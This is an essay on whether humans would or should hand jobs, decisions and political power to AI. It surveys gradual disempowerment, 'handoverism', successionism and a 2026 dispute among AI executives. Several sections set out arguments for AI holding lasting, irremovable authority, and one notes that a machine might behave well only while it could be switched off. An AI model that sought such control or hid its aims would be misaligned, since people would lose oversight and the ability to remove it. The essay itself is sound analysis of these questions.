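# Would people surrender agency and meaning to AI that takes over their jobs and positions of power?

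## What surrendering agency to machines would mean

Agency is the capacity to set one's own ends and to affect what happens by one's own decisions. People often give up small amounts of it, usually without regret, as when a passenger lets a pilot fly or a saver lets a fund manager pick shares. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can do professional work have raised the prospect of a much larger surrender, in which machines do most jobs and hold the positions from which people now run firms, hospitals and governments. Philosophers, economists and AI developers disagree about this, often because they are answering different questions: whether people should let it happen, whether they would if given the choice, and whether it will happen regardless of what they want. Someone can think that giving machines such power would be wrong, expect most voters to refuse, and still believe that it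 will happen.

### Tasks, decisions and power

Suppose a manager draws up the nursing rosters at a large hospital. At first she lets an AI system draft each month's roster and corrects the draft herself, because the software has no record of which nurse is looking after a dying father. After a year or so, the drafts are good enough that she approves them unread. The hospital's board later notices that her approval changes nothing, abolishes her post and has the system send rosters straight to the wards.

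While the manager was still correcting the software's drafts, she had given up only carrying out the task. The software did the arithmetic, but she decided who worked on Christmas Day. When she stopped reading the drafts, she gave up making those decisions too. When she lost her post, she lost power over others, since two hundred nurses had worked the hours she set. These losses can happen separately or in a different order. For example, a delivery driver who follows the route on a screen does the whole task while deciding almost nothing about it, and a head of state who signs whatever the ministers send holds high office without making any decisions.

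Delegation means letting another person or a machine act or decide for you while you keep the right to take the task back. The manager was delegating for as long as she held the post, since she was still entitled to write the next roster herself. But after two years without practice, she may not have been able to write a good one, and the right to take a task back is of little use to someone who has forgotten how to do it.

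The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority from real authority. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, such as that of a director, a minister or a voter. Real authority is actual control over the outcome, and it tends to lie with whoever has the information. A manager who signs rosters without reading them keeps formal authority over them but has almost no real authority. Reading the drafts may not be enough to get it back. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers keep the final signature. For example, a manager choosing among three proposed rosters doesn't see the alternatives the system left out.

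Some of that authority leaves the hospital altogether. Park describes "stacked delegation", in which an organisation delegates to an AI system whose seller has already fixed, during training, how far its recommendations can move. Hospital staff can reword their instructions to the system, but they cannot retrain it. Park measures these shifts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure, given here in nats, of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the system recommends the cautious option 90 per cent of the time on a neutral description of a case, getting it to recommend the alternative just as often takes a shift of 0.51 nats. From 99 per cent it takes 1.61, about three times as much, and if the seller's training permits less than that, no instruction from the hospital will reverse the advice. Park tested one open-weight model (one that anyone can download) before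 and after this kind of training. Afterwards, its recommendations shifted far less under legitimate pressure from the context. The evidence for commercial models is indirect, because their makers do not disclose how they train them.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stresses that it is always relative to somebody and to some level. By that definition, the hospital's manager has lost control of the rosters but the board has not, because it still says how many nurses each ward needs and gets them. The paper also points out that people can lose control without any machine gaining it. For example, the board could no longer achieve its goal if the software failed and nobody left at the hospital could put a roster together.

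A handover goes further, giving AI systems lasting authority over the direction of a society, not just over particular tasks. The board can cancel its software contract next spring, but a society might be unable to reverse a handover. In 2026 critics began to speak of "handoverism", which Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’*, explains as the idea that humanity will, or should, hand control of its future to AI. This definition covers both a forecast and a recommendation, so people who accept only the forecast may resent the label. Parekh also reports a narrower usage from the essayist Scott Alexander, in which people still put human interests first but conclude that well-designed AI systems in control might serve those interests best. Alexander contrasts this with successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even if human interests suffer, which almost everyone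 who works on AI safety opposes.

### By choice, under pressure, or by habit

The manager asked for the first drafts because she wanted her evenings back, so she surrendered that work by choice. The board may have had less freedom. Suppose a neighbouring hospital had already cut its rostering staff and put the savings into higher pay, and nurses were leaving to work there. The board would then have given up the post under competitive pressure, perhaps reluctantly. No one ever decided to leave the drafts unread. The manager skimmed one in a busy week, found that it caused no trouble, and skimmed the next, so there was no point at which she or anyone else could have objected.

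Each of these routes can lead to the loss of a task, a decision or an office. Voters might choose to give a machine a seat in government. An army might automate its command because its enemy had, and ministers might fall into the habit of signing whatever the software gives them. The routes differ mostly in how easily the loss can be reversed. People who chose to hand something over can take it back if the terms allow it. But a hospital that restores its human managers while its rivals do not will be the only one paying for them, and a person who has not noticed a loss will not try to reverse it.

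Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe how pressure and habit might lead a whole civilisation into gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as machines replace people in running them. As Chin and colleagues summarise the argument, the incentives inside each of these institutions could pull it away from what people want, until humans can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. This could happen without the machines rebelling and without any single step looking like a handover.

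### Meaning, purpose and dignity

People who worry about surrendering agency to machines often worry about what they would have left to live for, and they use the words "meaning", "purpose" and "dignity" without clearly distinguishing them. Here, a life has meaning if it seems worthwhile to the person living it. Purpose is having something to do that matters, and dignity is a standing that others must respect.

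The former manager, on a decent pension, may still find meaning in her grandchildren and the choir but lose a sense of purpose because nothing much depends on her any more. A nurse on an understaffed ward can have the opposite problem if she dreads every shift even though patients would die without her. Dignity can suffer even when a person keeps both meaning and purpose. If the system puts a nurse on nights for three months, and nobody in the hospital owes her an explanation or has the power to change it, she has a grievance about her standing, even if she likes her life and her work matters as much as before. A pension would not resolve that grievance, and a more accurate roster might not either.

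### Butler, Keynes and Joy

Much of the present argument predates electronic computers. On 13 June 1863, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" that applied the theory of evolution to engines and clocks. Butler argued that machines develop from one generation to the next, with usefulness to people playing the role that natural selection plays among animals. People were giving machines ever more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would in time be to them what intellect had been to humanity. Humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. Butler thought man would probably be "better off in his state of domestication" than in his wild one, since machines would depend on people to feed and repair them and so would treat them well.

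Butler then called for the destruction of every machine. If people could not do it, he wrote, that proved that their servitude had already begun and that they were "absolutely acquiescent" in it. The letter is half a joke, and the inference is shaky, because people can depend on something without obeying it. London could not have given up its water supply in 1863, but the waterworks did not govern the city. Still, Butler saw that people who depend comfortably on machines might lose the power to reverse that dependence, and keeping that power is what separates delegation from a handover. He reworked the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a professor persuades the people that machines will supplant them, and they destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years.

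In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes worried that people would lose their purpose, but hardly worried that they would lose power to machines. He assumed people would stay in charge, and even listed a willingness to entrust scientific matters to science among the conditions for getting rich. He predicted that within a hundred years the standard of living in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high. "Technological unemployment", which he called a new disease, would be temporary, and the struggle for subsistence would be over or nearly so. Because evolution had shaped human impulses for that struggle, its end would deprive mankind "of its traditional purpose", and Keynes thought of the readjustment "with dread". He expected that people would still want some work to be content, and proposed sharing what remained in three-hour shifts or a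 fifteen-hour week.

Keynes's evidence was mainly his impressions of the rich. He called them an advance guard spying out the promised land for everybody else, and judged that most of those with an independent income and no duties or ties had "failed disastrously" at living well. He also mentioned nervous breakdowns among the wives of prosperous men, who no longer had their traditional tasks to do. This is thin evidence about people in general. Working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, according to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, and most of the later gains in productivity went to the well-off. Keynes's dread has therefore not been fairly tested on whole populations, though smaller groups have since lived with money and without jobs.

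Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, discussed power and purpose together in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* magazine published in April 2000. Joy reprinted a passage he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He had not learned until he turned the page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who had killed three people with home-made bombs. Joy condemned the crimes but thought the reasoning deserved an answer.

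Kaczynski's passage supposes that machines come to do everything better than people can. In one branch of the argument, people let machines make more and more of their decisions because the results are better, without voting for this or having power seized from them. Society eventually grows so complicated that no human could take the decisions back, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. In the other branch, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else's labour. If the elite is kind, it looks after everyone else and supplies them with hobbies, and they live like domestic animals, roughly as Butler had described. Joy himself proposed that researchers relinquish certain lines of work in robotics, genetics and nanotechnology before people became dependent on the machines.

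The first branch extends the hospital manager's story to a whole society. Unlike Butler's letter, it gives a reason for each step, since every act of reliance is sensible at the time. The argument also assumes that almost nobody will keep the skill and spare capacity to go back, which Kaczynski did little to support. Hospitals keep generators for power cuts, at some expense, and a society might keep people who can govern it for much the same reason.

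### The question in December 2026

None of these writers had seen a machine that could do the manager's job. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures them by their time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours on software tasks, and that its successor, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve, with a wide uncertainty range of roughly 5 to 66 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities models need for AI research were still improving fast and were becoming harder to measure.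 Models do worse where success is hard to check. METR's staff judged none of the tests that models designed for them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The research group Epoch AI has tried models on its own office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models met 65 per cent of the standards for human employees, and that every piece of work had to be corrected or rejected. The newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, tested in November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), also fell short of the employee standard. But Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, from its test because a model usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Rostering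 is closer to making a chart than to planning research, since anyone can check whether a ward has enough nurses. Employers therefore already have to decide, one task at a time, what to hand over to machines.

By November 2026, leaders of AI companies were publicly disputing whether people should ever give machines decision-making power, and four positions had emerged. One is that people should hand over a large share of their decisions, perhaps including those of government, once machines reliably decide better. A second is that people should keep control even where they would decide worse, because governing their own lives has value apart from the results. A third, bleaker view is that competition will determine the outcome, because firms and states that insist on human decisions will lose to those that don't. The fourth is that people will keep much of the work and power, because a machine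 needs more than better performance at a task to be given a job, and more still to be given a position of power.

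## The case for handing decisions to better machines

Most people who favour a handover argue that it would serve human interests. They expect machines to become better than people at curing diseases, preventing disasters and running institutions, and they ask why anyone should accept worse results just to keep a human in charge. In an October 2026 essay, "Against Against Handover", Scott Alexander applied this reasoning to government. He argued that because the state provides services, people may automate it as they automated telephone exchanges and bank counters, if the machines are good enough at governing.

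The argument depends mostly on its first step. A passport office certainly provides a service. It applies a rule about who is a citizen, and software that applied the rule faster and with fewer mistakes would leave nearly everyone better off. But a parliament wrote that rule, probably after a bitter debate, and it is hard to say who the customer was. Someone can accept a modest handover, in which software runs the passport office, and still reject an ambitious one, in which it also makes the rule.

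### Five versions of a handover

Alexander described five versions, which Parekh lists in order of their distance from human government: "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". The names are open to some interpretation. The first recalls the Turkish republic, whose army saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular constitution and removed elected governments several times. An AI in that role would presumably leave everyday politics to people and step in only when they broke the basic rules. "President Claude", named after Anthropic's AI model, suggests a machine in one high office, perhaps alongside human courts and legislators. In a "Parliament of Angels", people would also lose the legislature, but no single machine would rule alone.

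Political philosophers use "night-watchman state" for a government that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. An AI system that governed this way would leave people free to run their own schools, firms and churches, but it would make the final decisions about the use of force, and people could not easily remove it. That may be why this version comes after the president, who does far more but might still lose an election.

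In the fifth version, quoted by Teslo (2026) in *Handing over humanity*, Alexander would let a godlike AI choose its own direction "for itself and for humanity" once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. (An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what people want or value.) He suggests simply telling it, "please arrange the world as you see fit". People would then keep whatever the machine left to them. That might be a lot, since a wise machine would presumably notice that people enjoy running things. But they would keep it only by the machine's permission, which some philosophers regard as domination even if the ruler is kind.

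Supporters often picture the result using Iain M. Banks's "Culture" novels, in which benevolent machines called Minds run a civilisation without scarcity and humans live well in their care. A novel can leave out how people came to live that way, and Teslo, a scientist and writer who is hostile to the idea, complains that concrete accounts of a handover are hard to find. Teslo considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by several prominent people in AI safety, the most concrete one.

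### Lives lost to human decisions

Another argument concerns deaths from accidents and illness, and needs no theory of the state. If a machine makes some life-or-death decision better than people do, some people will die unnecessarily if humans insist on making it. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others reason similarly. In their view, once AI has clearly proved better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, it would be irrational and perhaps wrong for people to insist on keeping control. Their usual example is the self-driving car.

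Driverless cars are a good example because there is data on their crashes. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) gives the company's results for more than 270 million miles driven by its driverless taxis in American cities up to June 2026. Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Over a distance in which people would have 1,000 injury crashes, Waymo's cars would have about 180, so a city that kept people at the wheel would be accepting about 820 extra crashes. Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to have only about three over Waymo's distance.

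The right to take risks with one's own life justifies mountaineering, but a driver also endangers passengers, cyclists and children on the pavement, who get nothing from the driver's enjoyment of being in control. A surgeon who overrules a more accurate diagnosis out of professional pride likewise puts the patient at risk. The case for handing such decisions to better machines is very hard to answer, and anyone who rejects it should be able to say how many injuries they would accept to keep humans in control.

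This argument supports delegating particular tasks to machines, though, which is less than a handover. Passengers in a driverless taxi delegate the driving but still choose the destination, and their city can still ban the taxis. A whole society could use machines for driving, diagnosis and air traffic control, and save just as many lives, without giving any of them lasting authority over the society's direction.

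### From driving to governing

Governing differs from driving because people disagree about what it should achieve. Almost everyone wants a car to arrive without hurting anyone, and injuries are fairly easy to count. A government has to decide how much to tax the young to pay for the care of the old, whether to admit refugees, and how much to spend on a rare disease. Even on the roads, Waymo's safety record doesn't help decide whether the speed limit should be 20 miles an hour or 30. A lower limit would save some lives and make everyone's trips longer, and people who agree about every fact can still disagree about whether the lives saved justify the delay.

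People also don't agree on how to measure a government's success. If a machine governed a country for ten years, its admirers might point to incomes and life expectancy while its critics pointed to inequality or the decline of religion. Choosing a measure in advance would help, but that choice is a large part of politics. And a government, unlike a taxi, can influence the measure it is judged by, such as by redefining unemployment or changing what citizens want until they like what they have.

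Someone who favours handing decisions to machines can give two answers. The first is to divide the work, so that voters settle the goals and machines find the best way of reaching them, much as ministers in theory already instruct civil servants. This preserves much of the case, because a lot of government, such as predicting floods or catching tax fraud, is a matter of means. But goals and means tend to be hard to separate in practice. A minister who asks for shorter hospital queues has not said how many kidney patients may wait longer so that hip patients wait less, so the machine carrying out the request would have to decide.

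The bolder answer is to have machines think about the goals too. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that it is very important to hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems, provided that they are aligned, coherent and well tested. The pseudonymous blogger, who wrote the piece as a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought, wants these systems to be philosophically reflective, with values that change as they reflect. If Europe's rulers had handed decisions in 1750 to a machine that faithfully served their values, it would have protected the slave trade. People today may well have moral blind spots as large, and a machine locked to their present values would preserve those blind spots.

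This answer addresses the disagreement about goals directly, but it assumes that some moral views are better than others, or at least that reflection tends to improve them, and that a machine's reflection would lead it to better views. A person who thinks that political disputes are mainly conflicts of interest will not accept that better reasoning could settle them, since the loser in a dispute over land may understand the winner's argument and still want the land.

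### A handover as the lesser evil

Some people would accept a handover even though they don't expect it to bring utopia. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that permanent human disempowerment under a hopefully benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome". But he thought nobody could now stop superintelligence, AI that surpasses the best people at virtually all intellectual tasks, and he saw no alternative to disempowerment once it existed. He most feared that everyone might die.

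The essay *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* gives a reason why a government, a coalition or humanity as a whole might choose to hand decisions to AI. The people in charge might worry that waiting for human approval, which takes hours or weeks, would leave their AI systems too little time to deal with an outside danger, such as a rogue superintelligence or a rival company about to build one. A machine that has to wait may lose to one that doesn't. The essay also suggests that, contrary to the usual expectation, technological progress might slow down soon after a handover, possibly within a couple of weeks. AI systems that shared human values would themselves be frightened by the speed of progress and, once in charge, might act on that fear.

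On this view, a machine only has to govern better than the likely alternative. Suppose a handover carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and carrying on without one carries 30 per cent. Someone who accepts those figures and cares mostly about avoiding catastrophe should choose the handover, even though one chance in ten is a terrible risk. But nobody knows the real figures, and the conclusion also depends on there being only two options. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the proposed alternatives to a handover are all either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI in the first place. If that is possible, a 10 per cent risk no longer looks prudent. The employee who talked to Teslo had already ruled that option out, and much of his conclusion follows from that.

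### Could anyone verify the machine's benevolence?

Alexander's fifth version begins only after people have satisfied themselves that the machine is aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever determine this, and if she is right, the condition might never be met.

Testing would help less than it does with driverless cars. Suppose an AI system makes 3,000 important decisions in a trial, each with the same independent probability *p* of causing a disaster. The probability of no disasters is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 1 in 1,000. A trial without a disaster would therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only disaster rates above about 1 in 1,000. A taxi company can rule out lower rates by driving more, since it can add millions of miles a week. A government has less opportunity to gather such evidence, because it makes fewer decisions that could ruin a country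 and a society would hand over control only once.

A second difficulty is that trials take place while people can correct the machine or switch it off, which they couldn't do after a full handover. A machine that behaved well only because people could switch it off would produce the same trial record as one that behaved well out of concern for them, so more trials would not solve the problem. Countries have had the same problem with human leaders, for example when a popular general cancelled the next election.

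Defenders can say that voters never verify that human rulers are benevolent either. Voters choose presidents on the evidence of speeches and a few years in office, and sometimes choose badly. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands certainty only from machines. But voters can tolerate a bad choice because they can remove a president, she needs thousands of other people to carry out her orders, and she will eventually die. The comparison therefore supports giving a machine an office that people can take back. Giving power to a machine that nobody could remove, and that needed nobody's cooperation, would require far stronger evidence of benevolence than any electorate has ever had.

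A more careful defender accepts all this but replies that the argument was always conditional. Both Alexander and Bentham's Bulldog would hand over decisions to a machine if it were aligned, so by their reasoning people should wait if nobody can tell whether it is. Inspecting a system's internal workings might one day reveal this, even though watching its behaviour cannot. The objection therefore doesn't refute the principle, but it means there is no occasion to act on it for now. It has less force against people who see a handover as the lesser evil, because they don't expect to be allowed to wait. They would accept a machine that was probably benevolent if the alternative was one that probably wasn't.

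### Machines as heirs

A small number of people, called successionists, would hand over the world to AI for reasons that have little to do with human interests. According to the journalist Sigal Samuel's definition, quoted in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026), they see AI as the next step in cosmic evolution and think it could become morally superior to people. They therefore consider it wrong to hold AI back or even to align it with human values, and would accept it taking over even if humanity went extinct.

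Ginevra Davis defends something close to this in her essay "The Silicon Man", which Teslo considers the best account of the impulse. Davis writes that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and compares humanity to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. Elon Musk has used the same comparison. According to Teslo, Musk first became interested in AI to fight the successionism of Google co-founder Larry Page, but now seems to have come to accept the idea. Teslo does not think many people share this view.

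Successionists and supporters of a handover might both vote to put a machine in charge, but they would disagree about what counted as failure. If the machine flourished and spread to other stars while people dwindled in misery, a supporter of a handover would call it a disaster, while a successionist might call it a success. Torres objects that the term "successionist" obscures a larger group who also want something posthuman to replace the human species, but insist that it be a transformed version of themselves, such as their minds uploaded to computers. Many of them reject AI successionism for that reason.

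The line is harder to draw for machines that revise their own values. An AI system that started out devoted to people might conclude, after long reflection, that human interests matter less than its designers had thought. The designers could prevent this by permanently fixing its concern for people, but they would lose some of the moral progress that made reflective machines attractive. If they left it free to reflect, they would accept some risk of succession.

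### The dispute of November 2026

This argument had circulated in the AI safety world for years before company leaders began to quarrel over it publicly. On 25 November 2026 Mills reported in Axios, citing people familiar with internal discussions, that a consensus had developed among some Anthropic employees that people would end up giving authority to superintelligent systems. These employees thought that in many cases this would be the right choice if people could do it safely, and better than struggling to stay in control. A spokesperson replied that Amodei had often publicly advocated human control of AI and that Anthropic trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Mills also mentioned a slide, several years old and revealed in litigation, that described the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

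Mills then collected Amodei's own earlier remarks, which differ in how much they would hand over. In February 2026 he made the argument from driverless cars, telling the New York Times that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn the decision over to AI, though society would need time to adapt. The same month he argued from competition, telling CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead scientific research and order humans around, as a professor directs graduate students. His essay "Machines of Loving Grace", also from 2024, comes closest to a handover. It describes, without recommending it, a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps on principles derived from human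 values.

Rival executives had already been criticising the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said earlier in the month that he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called the expectation of a handover a "silent consensus" in AI safety circles, and told Mills that not everyone who expects a handover thinks it would be good. Mowshowitz reads Axios's phrase "top AI executives" as largely code for a line that OpenAI often spreads. The executives' rivalry with Anthropic bears on their motives but doesn't settle whether they are right.

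Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished between AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, and AI that governs society. Axios stood by its report. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei also accused rival chief executives of using slogans, and that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei did not address his previous remarks on the subject.

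His distinction works well enough for the cars and the hospitals, but less well for the economy in his essay, because a machine that decides what everyone gets is both completing a task and governing. It is also unclear what the democratic condition excludes. A parliament could vote by a large majority to put a machine in charge permanently, and whether such consent would make the result legitimate is a separate question.

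Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's writing and the much more explicit statements of other Anthropic leaders make it reasonable to infer that he supports a handover. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said in 2025 that he expected a "handoff", according to Parekh, though a person can expect something without wanting it. Williams adds that the view is mainstream among effective altruists, who have strong influence on AI safety and on Anthropic. Mowshowitz reaches the opposite conclusion about Amodei. He finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said publicly, and calls the Axios framing uncharitable because anyone who lets Claude write code is already giving it some power to decide. The closest he found to contrary evidence was a slide from a 2023 company presentation, which he doubts was fully approved. Mowshowitz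 is more convincing about Amodei's stated views. But he also criticizes most AI companies for knowing that a handover is deeply unwanted and having no better plan, and a sincere denial doesn't answer that criticism.

Estimates of how many insiders favour a handover are largely guesswork. Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies, and a higher share of people in core roles inside them, either welcome a handover or are resigned to it. Her figure is an impression from conversations, and she had been in San Francisco for three weeks. Williams repeats the estimate to support his own case, but this is not independent evidence. People who think a handover would be wrong may also be more or less willing than others to discuss it with a visitor, which could skew the estimate in either direction.

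Amodei also expects that people will often want "to stay in charge", even where a machine would decide better. This conflicts with his critics' view that he cares only about results, because it implies that making the decision is worth something in itself.

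## The case for keeping control even at a cost

The idea that people should rule themselves even if someone else would rule them better is much older than AI. In 1905, weeks before he became Britain's prime minister, Henry Campbell-Bannerman argued for Irish home rule by saying that good government could never be a substitute for government by the people themselves. Independence movements in Asia and Africa later gave much the same answer to colonial officials who defended their rule by pointing to the railways. But colonial governments were rarely good, so people could reject them for their results alone. AI might test the principle harder, because it might govern better even by the standards of the people it governed. Those who would still refuse to be governed by AI argue from freedom, from the conflicts between people's wishes, and from the value of governing as an activity.

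### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is unfree, even if the master never beats him or gives him orders and the slave does as he likes all day. The master could interfere whenever he chose and nobody could stop him, so the slave has to watch his moods and keep him happy. Pettit calls this domination, which means being subject to a power that could interfere at will, whether or not it ever does. If freedom only meant that nobody interferes, the slave would be free for as long as the master's good mood lasted, which Pettit thinks is plainly wrong. In *Just Freedom* (2014), he uses the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband indulges her in almost everything. She is still unfree, because law and custom let him stop at any time.

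Governments can interfere with people too, but Pettit argues that laws do not dominate people who share equally in controlling them. Someone who loses a vote should be able to see the result as bad luck rather than the act of a hostile will that has power over her. Elections, courts and a free press help make that attitude reasonable. People would have no such control over a machine that nobody could overrule or remove, even if it took careful account of their views.

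In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) points out that rulers have always depended on soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate. If autonomous weapons replaced the soldiers, software replaced the officials, and the state drew its revenue from data centres, rulers could ignore everybody else. Ball thinks people could lose their power this way while still voting at every election. His warning also applies to a president or a company with obedient machines. Anyone who rejects a handover to AI because it would create a master therefore also has to prevent a few people from using AI to become masters.

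Suppose, though, that engineers could build an AI that aimed mainly at human welfare and could not change its aims. If the trouble with a kind master is that his kindness could end, this AI seems to avoid that trouble. The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have criticised Pettit along similar lines, arguing that someone else's power reduces a person's freedom only to the extent that its holder is likely to use it. On this view, if the AI had no chance of turning cruel, its power to be cruel would not reduce anyone's freedom.

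But the people could change even if the machine didn't. Suppose that after fifty years a region wants to give up modern medicine and farm by hand, knowing that more of its children will die. A machine devoted to welfare might refuse, and they couldn't overrule it. In one respect they would be worse off than Nora, because her husband might have changed his mind. Pettit's objection covers both the risk that the kindness will end and the fact that people would need the machine's permission to live as they chose. Fixed aims would make that dependence permanent.

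Engineers could also give the machine the aim of returning power whenever people ask for it. A machine that reliably did this would not dominate anybody, provided that people could still run things afterwards. But people would have kept the right to take the task back, so they would have delegated it rather than handed it over. An AI with unchangeable aims can escape Pettit's argument only by leaving the final say to people.

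None of this proves that freedom is worth more than everything a kind master might provide. A woman waiting for a kidney could agree that she would be unfree under an AI's control and still prefer that arrangement if the AI would find her a kidney quickly.

### Conflicting wills

The essayist Jack Despain Zhou, who describes himself as neither a specialist nor an expert, doubts that there is a single human will for a machine to serve. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) rejects "coherent extrapolated volition", an idea the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. It is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, so far as their wishes then agreed. Zhou thinks nobody has such a volition. He describes every person, group and AI system as a coalition of wills struggling for control. He argues that because no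 complex mind is perfectly aligned even with itself, nobody could perfectly align a machine with humanity.

Suppose a small town has money for one new building, and its three voters rank the options as follows.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Library | Pool | Clinic |
| Ben | Pool | Clinic | Library |
| Carla | Clinic | Library | Pool |

A town's three voters are choosing whether to build a library, a pool or a clinic. Anna and Carla prefer the library to the pool, Anna and Ben prefer the pool to the clinic, and Ben and Carla prefer the clinic to the library. Whichever building the town chooses, two of the three voters would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. An AI system told to do what the town wants would have to choose a voting rule or an order of votes, and that choice would determine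 which building the town got.

Town councils face the same paradox and still put up buildings, because they vote and most people accept the result, even though somebody loses. A doctor can likewise help a patient who wants both to stop smoking and to have a cigarette. So even if perfect alignment is impossible, a machine might serve conflicting wills tolerably well, and human governments have never done more than that. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. If people with such different wishes could settle that question, it would be hard to argue that their wills cannot be combined at all.

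Zhou's argument about permanence is stronger. He writes that "a permanent peace means permanent losers", whereas a council's losers can try again at the next election. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 1983 that cycles like the town's may help keep democracies stable, because the losers can always hope to assemble a different majority. If the town built a library, Ben could approach Carla about a clinic next time. A machine with the final say could end that hope, even if it had weighed everyone's wishes fairly when it decided.

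Still, Zhou goes too far when he says that permanent losers are right to reject their own disempowerment. Slaveholders lost their power over other people, we hope permanently, and they were wrong to reject that loss. Democracies also try to put some questions beyond ordinary politics. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. A supporter of Alexander's "Night Watchman" could say that the machine would likewise only enforce a few basic rules while people argued about everything else. Zhou's claim that there is "no view from nowhere" offers an answer, since the rules would reflect the will of whoever wrote them. That is also true of Germany's constitution, but it allows the people to replace it with a new one. A Night Watchman that allowed people to do the same would leave them in charge.

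Zhou also worries that AI is already making people less different from one another. He hears the voice of Anthropic's Claude in conference slides, videos and emails from supposedly serious people. He contrasts this with his own style, which the model Fable 5.2 can often identify from ten or twelve messages. He accepts that some artists use these models to make original work. This is one writer's impression, and people can use similar sentences to ask for different things. But if a model drafted most letters to members of parliament, some of the disagreements that Zhou values might disappear before anyone could vote on them.

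### Governing as something worth doing

Some opponents of handing government over to AI care about good laws but also want people to be the ones who make them. People can feel the same way about games. A friend of Zhou's asked Claude to improve a "tool-assisted speedrun" of *Pokémon Blue*, in which people use software to work out the fastest possible way to finish the game. The friend had never run the game before and had a world record within a couple of days. The record is genuine, but someone who had spent years on the game might feel that the friend had missed the point.

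Teslo objects that even the happy versions of a handover would leave people kept in comfort in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, and has seen almost no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, she adds that AI inverts the founding myth of Silicon Valley, since for the first time the stated goal of a technology is to reduce human agency. That is a little too sweeping, because autopilots and thermostats also took decisions away from people, though their makers never proposed that they run a country.

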